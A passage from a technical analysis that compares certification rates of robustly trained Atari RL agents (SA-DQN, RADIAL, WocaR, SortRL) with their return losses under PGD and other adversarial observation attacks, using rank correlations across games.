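| | DQN | 0.000 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 100% |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN (overlap) | 0.994 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.1% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (bound) | 0.932 | 32,545 | 30,930 | 28,050 | 5.0% |
| | RADIAL-A3C (overlap) | 0.923 | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,885 | 8.2% |
| | SA-DQN | 0.602 | 45,870 | 44,300 | 0.0 | 3.4% |
| | A3C | 0.000 | 34,420 | 31,040 | 0.0 | 9.8% |
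| | RADIAL-DQN (bound) | 0.000 | 40,815 | 4,240 | 0.0 | 89.6% |
| | DQN | 0.000 | 43,390 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

Oikarinen and colleagues report each return with a margin of error, which they call a standard error in one place and a standard deviation in another. It is almost certainly a standard error. For the ordinary DQN in BankHeist, their margin is 5.7. Zhang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 24.1 for that agent, which implies a standard error of 5.4 over 20 runs.

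### RoadRunner

The SA-DQN in RoadRunner is the clearest example of a middling certification rate that doesn't show how well an agent does under attack. Its rate was 0.602, and it scored 44,300 under PGD but 0.0 on the greedy estimate. The RADIAL-DQN trained on overlaps had a rate of 0.994 and scored about 45,000 on both. The two agents look about equally robust under PGD, but the SA-DQN looks worthless under attack by the greedy estimate.

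These figures alone don't settle the argument for either side. About 40 per cent of the SA-DQN's decisions lack a certificate, so it plays badly on about that share of decisions in the greedy run, and a score of 0 isn't surprising. But the verifier's bounds may be too loose, and the PGD attack may be too weak.

At the larger budget of 3/255, the PGD attack cut the SA-DQN's return to 20,170 and the RADIAL-DQN's to 39,560. At 5/255, it cut them to 3,350 and 23,820. The SA-DQN evidently had narrower margins, which is consistent with its certification rate. A stronger attack at 1/255 is therefore more likely to succeed against it, but nobody has shown that one does.

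Other agents with similar rates lost very different shares of their return under attack. The RADIAL-A3C agent in BankHeist, with a rate of 0.627, lost 41 per cent on the greedy estimate, whereas the SA-DQN in RoadRunner lost everything. In Pong, an agent with a rate of 0.755 lost nothing. One would expect this difference between games if a wrong move in Pong often does no harm.

Even within one game, agents with the same certification rate can lose very different shares of their return under attack. In RoadRunner, the ordinary A3C agent and the RADIAL-DQN trained on the loss bound both had a rate of 0.000. PGD reduced the A3C agent's return by a tenth and the RADIAL-DQN's by nine tenths.

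### A rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation summarises a table like this one. It is the correlation between the agents' ranks by certification rate and their ranks by loss. A value of −1 means that an agent with a higher rate always loses less, and a value of 0 means that there is no such tendency.

Across all 25 agents, those with higher rates tended to lose less under PGD (the correlation between rate and loss is −0.72). Much of this correlation comes from the eight agents with a rate of 0.000. The rate can't distinguish the five DQNs among them, which lost 90 per cent or more, from the other three, which are ordinary A3C agents that lost 10 per cent or less.

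Without those eight agents the correlation is −0.61, over 17 points. Eight of the 17 are Freeway and Pong agents that lost nothing, so there is nothing to rank within those two games. The evidence that remains comes from five agents in BankHeist and four in RoadRunner:

- In BankHeist the correlation is exactly −1. If rate and loss had nothing to do with each other, five agents would line up this way once in 120 times.
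- In RoadRunner it is −0.4. Four agents in random order would give −0.4 or lower in 9 of the 24 possible orders, so this is no evidence of anything.

The BankHeist result is also weaker than it looks. The two agents with the lowest rates and the largest losses were trained with A3C and the other three with DQN, so the training algorithm could explain both differences. The losses are small, too. The RADIAL-A3C agent at the bottom lost 55.5 points, with a standard error of about 73. Each row comes from a single training run.

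Across the same 17 agents, the correlation between the certification rate and the greedy estimate is −0.71. This does not independently confirm the earlier result, because the rate and the greedy estimate both come from a verifier's bounds on the network's outputs. Loose bounds lower both numbers, whatever a real adversary could do. When every state in an episode has a certificate, the greedy run is the same as the clean run, so its loss is zero by construction.

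### The level of the score and the loss under attack

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that their greedy estimate is a better indicator of robust performance than the certification rate. As evidence they cite Freeway and Pong, where the SA-DQN has the higher rate but, they write, the RADIAL-DQN has higher greedy estimates and higher returns under PGD. (In this argument, RADIAL-DQN always means the version trained on overlaps.)

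In Freeway the figures are right, but they concern something that the rate was never meant to measure. The return under attack is the clean return minus the loss, so

difference in return under attack = difference in clean return − difference in loss.

On Freeway, the RADIAL-DQN scored 33.35 under a PGD attack of 1/255, and the SA-DQN scored 30.0. The RADIAL-DQN already led by 3.2 points in clean play. The other 0.15 points of the gap come from the RADIAL-DQN scoring slightly more under attack than without it, which is within the margin of error. The SA-DQN has a certification rate of 1.000 and lost no points under attack, as the proof for fully certified episodes requires.

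Anyone choosing an agent to deploy would still prefer the RADIAL-DQN, and the greedy estimate correctly ranks it higher because the estimate is itself a return and so reflects how well the agent plays. A certification rate doesn't measure this, so it has to be read together with the clean return. For example, the RADIAL-DQN trained on the loss bound, whose actions may barely depend on the screen, has a rate of 1.000 and the lowest clean score of the four.

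If anything, the losses in Freeway suggest that agents with higher certification rates do better under attack. At 5/255, the SA-DQN lost 7.8 per cent of its clean return and the RADIAL-DQN lost 12.3 per cent.

The Pong results at 1/255 don't support the argument. The SA-DQN, with a rate of 1.000, and the RADIAL-DQN, with 0.894, both scored 21.0 in clean play, under PGD and on the greedy estimate. Their scores differed only at 5/255, where PGD reduced the SA-DQN to −19.75 and left the RADIAL-DQN at 21.0. Oikarinen and colleagues measured neither the rate nor the greedy estimate at that budget. The greedy estimate at 1/255 was the same for both agents, so it didn't predict that difference either.

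The Pong result does show the risk of carrying a rate over to another budget. Suppose every state that one agent visits has a certified radius of 1.2/255, so the agent's rate is 1 at 1/255 and 0 at 5/255. A second agent has no certificate in a tenth of its states and a radius of 6/255 in the rest, so its rate is 0.9 at both budgets. The order of the two agents reverses between the two budgets, and you can't tell this from the rates at 1/255 alone.

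### The opening of Freeway

Only one experiment, on the opening of Freeway, compares the certification rate directly with an exhaustive search for the worst outcome. The greedy estimate disagreed with the exhaustive search in only three episodes. Oikarinen and colleagues report that the certification rate "did not show as strong of a correlation". They plot the three measures against the budget but don't give a correlation coefficient.

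The test is small, covering one game and one agent, the RADIAL-DQN, with apparently 20 episodes at each budget. The horizon is also short. One description gives it as 80 frames, or 20 decisions at one action per four frames, and another gives it as 80 steps, which could mean 80 decisions.

The greedy estimate also has an advantage in this comparison, because it automatically agrees with the exhaustive search in any episode where every state has a certificate. Neither method then has an alternative action to try. The RADIAL-DQN's certification rate in Freeway is 0.998 at 1/255. If its uncertified states were spread evenly, 96 per cent of 20-decision openings would contain none (0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96), and the two methods would have to agree on all of those.

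A more basic problem is that the experiment varies the budget and keeps the agent the same. A larger budget permits every disturbance that a smaller one does, so as the budget grows, neither the rate on a given set of states nor the share of episodes that survive an exhaustive search can rise. The two are therefore positively correlated for any agent, and a weaker correlation has to come from the shapes of their curves. For example, the rate may fall gradually while the share of surviving episodes drops all at once, when the adversary first becomes able to change one decisive action.

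So the result doesn't show whether the agent with the higher rate loses less when two agents face the same budget. Testing that would require running the exhaustive search on many agents at one budget.

Wu and colleagues came closer to this when they certified both the actions and the returns of smoothed agents. Freeway did better than Pong on both certificates. The two must agree to some extent, because the search opens a new branch exactly where the certificate for an action runs out. Rankings of agents within one game could still differ, since a single small radius at a decisive step, like the gate in the first corridor, can greatly reduce the certified return while hardly changing the average radius.

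### Training for the worst case

An agent could also have a low rate by design, if its training protected only the states where a wrong action is seriously harmful. Liang, Sun and colleagues developed a method along these lines, called WocaR, in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). Like Oikarinen and colleagues, they object that single-step bounds ignore where an attack leads the agent.

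The method adds three things to ordinary training:

1. A verifier lists the actions that an adversary might force in each state, as in the search for the absolute worst case. An extra network then learns the return the agent would get if the adversary always forced the worst action on the list. For action a in state s this is the expected value of r + γ · min Q̲(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ runs over the list for s′. The network learns from the agent's stored experience, so nobody has to train an attacker.
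2. The agent learns to prefer actions for which this worst-case value is high, as well as the ordinary value.
3. A penalty discourages the agent from changing its action under disturbance, and it weighs more heavily in important states. The weight is the highest Q-value in the state minus the lowest.

Even if the extra network learned perfectly, it would give only a lower bound on the worst-case return, for the same reason that the exhaustive search does.

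The weight in the third step is D(s), the measure of danger at a state, computed from the network's own estimates. Liang and colleagues show a Pong state with a high weight, where the ball is close to the agent's paddle, and one with a low weight, where the choice of action makes little difference.

Nie and colleagues give certification rates for the resulting DQN agents at 1/255. The rate in Pong is only 0.591, the lowest among the robustly trained Pong agents they list, yet the agent won every game 21 to 0 under PGD at 1/255 and 3/255. We would expect this if the uncertified states were the harmless ones, although neither paper checks which states those are. In the other three games the rates are between 0.968 and 0.999, so the weighting doesn't generally lower the rate.

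### Higher rates and larger budgets

Nie and colleagues' agents, built on the SortRL network, have the highest rates overall: 0.9969 in BankHeist, 0.9994 in Freeway, 0.9998 in RoadRunner and 1.000 in Pong. None of them lost a measurable amount of return at 1/255, but hardly any of the robustly trained DQNs did either, so comparing returns at that budget doesn't distinguish an agent with a rate of 0.59 from one with a rate of 1.

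Differences between agents appear at 5/255. Each cell in the next table gives an agent's certification rate at 1/255, followed by its loss under a ten-step PGD attack at 5/255. The rates for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN are from the long table above, with one more digit.

| Game | SA-DQN | WocaR-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | SortRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 60.20%, loses 93% | 98.41%, loses 92% | 99.42%, loses 46% | 99.98%, loses 6% |
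| BankHeist | 97.63%, loses 9% | 96.75%, loses 10% | 98.17%, loses 12% | 99.69%, loses 0.5% |
| Freeway | 100%, loses 8% | 99.90%, loses 32% | 99.82%, loses 12% | 99.94%, loses 0% |
| Pong | 100%, loses 97% | 59.05%, loses 99% | 89.49%, loses 0% | 100%, loses 0% |

The rank correlations are −1 in RoadRunner, −0.6 in Freeway, −0.5 in Pong and −0.4 in BankHeist, each from four agents. All have the sign expected if agents with higher rates do better under attack. Without SortRL, the correlations become −1, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, but with only three agents each they provide almost no information.

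SortRL's agents probably did well more because of how they were trained than because of their certification rates. Nie and colleagues set the target margin in training in proportion to the strongest disturbance the agent should resist, and they tested their agents at budgets up to 20/255. SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN trained against disturbances of only 1/255. If the SortRL agents trained for wider margins, that would explain both their small losses at 5/255 and their high rates at 1/255.

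In RoadRunner, the WocaR-DQN had certificates for 98 per cent of its decisions at 1/255 and the SA-DQN for only 60 per cent, yet both lost the same share of their returns under attack at 5/255.

The rates in the table come from more than one kind of verifier. SortRL's certificate is normally computed directly from the margin between scores, but for Atari, Nie and colleagues added two ordinary layers to the end of the network and bounded them with intervals. A gap of half a percentage point between two methods could therefore be due as much to the tightness of the bounds as to differences between the agents.

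### When the attack gets stronger

Every loss reported so far comes from an attack that may have missed the most harmful disturbances. Nie and colleagues repeated some tests with stronger attacks, including 30-step PGD and a method that tries several random starting points and keeps the one with the lowest estimated Q-value. In BankHeist at 5/255, this changed which agent came out ahead. Under the ten-step attack, the RADIAL-DQN scored 1,182.5 and the SA-DQN 1,130. Under the stronger attacks, the RADIAL-DQN fell to 518.5 and the SA-DQN stayed at 1,126. The RADIAL-DQN has the slightly higher certification rate, 0.981 against 0.976, so the agent with the higher rate did better only under the weaker attack.

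Liang and colleagues tested agents against the learned adversary PA-AD at 3/255, and their WocaR-DQN had the highest return in both Pong and BankHeist. In Pong it scored 19.7, compared with 18.7 for the SA-DQN and 13.2 for the RADIAL-DQN. In BankHeist it scored 754, compared with 489 for the SA-DQN and 508 for the RADIAL-DQN. Since the WocaR-DQN has the lowest certification rate of the three in both games, this looks like strong evidence against the idea that agents with higher rates do better under attack.

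This comparison is imperfect, though, because these agents may not be the ones whose certification rates we know. The SA-DQN in BankHeist has a clean return of 1,245 with a standard deviation of 14, which matches the version that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD, not the version trained with convex relaxation. The PGD version has a certification rate of 0.0. The RADIAL-DQN has a clean return of 1,178, well below the 1,349.5 that Oikarinen and colleagues report.

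Both papers report the same clean returns and the same returns under PGD at 3/255 for the WocaR-DQN, so it doesn't have this problem. In Pong, where its rate at 1/255 is 0.591, PA-AD caused 3 per cent of the possible loss. In BankHeist, where its rate is 0.968, PA-AD caused 38 per cent, while PGD at the same budget caused only 0.5 per cent.
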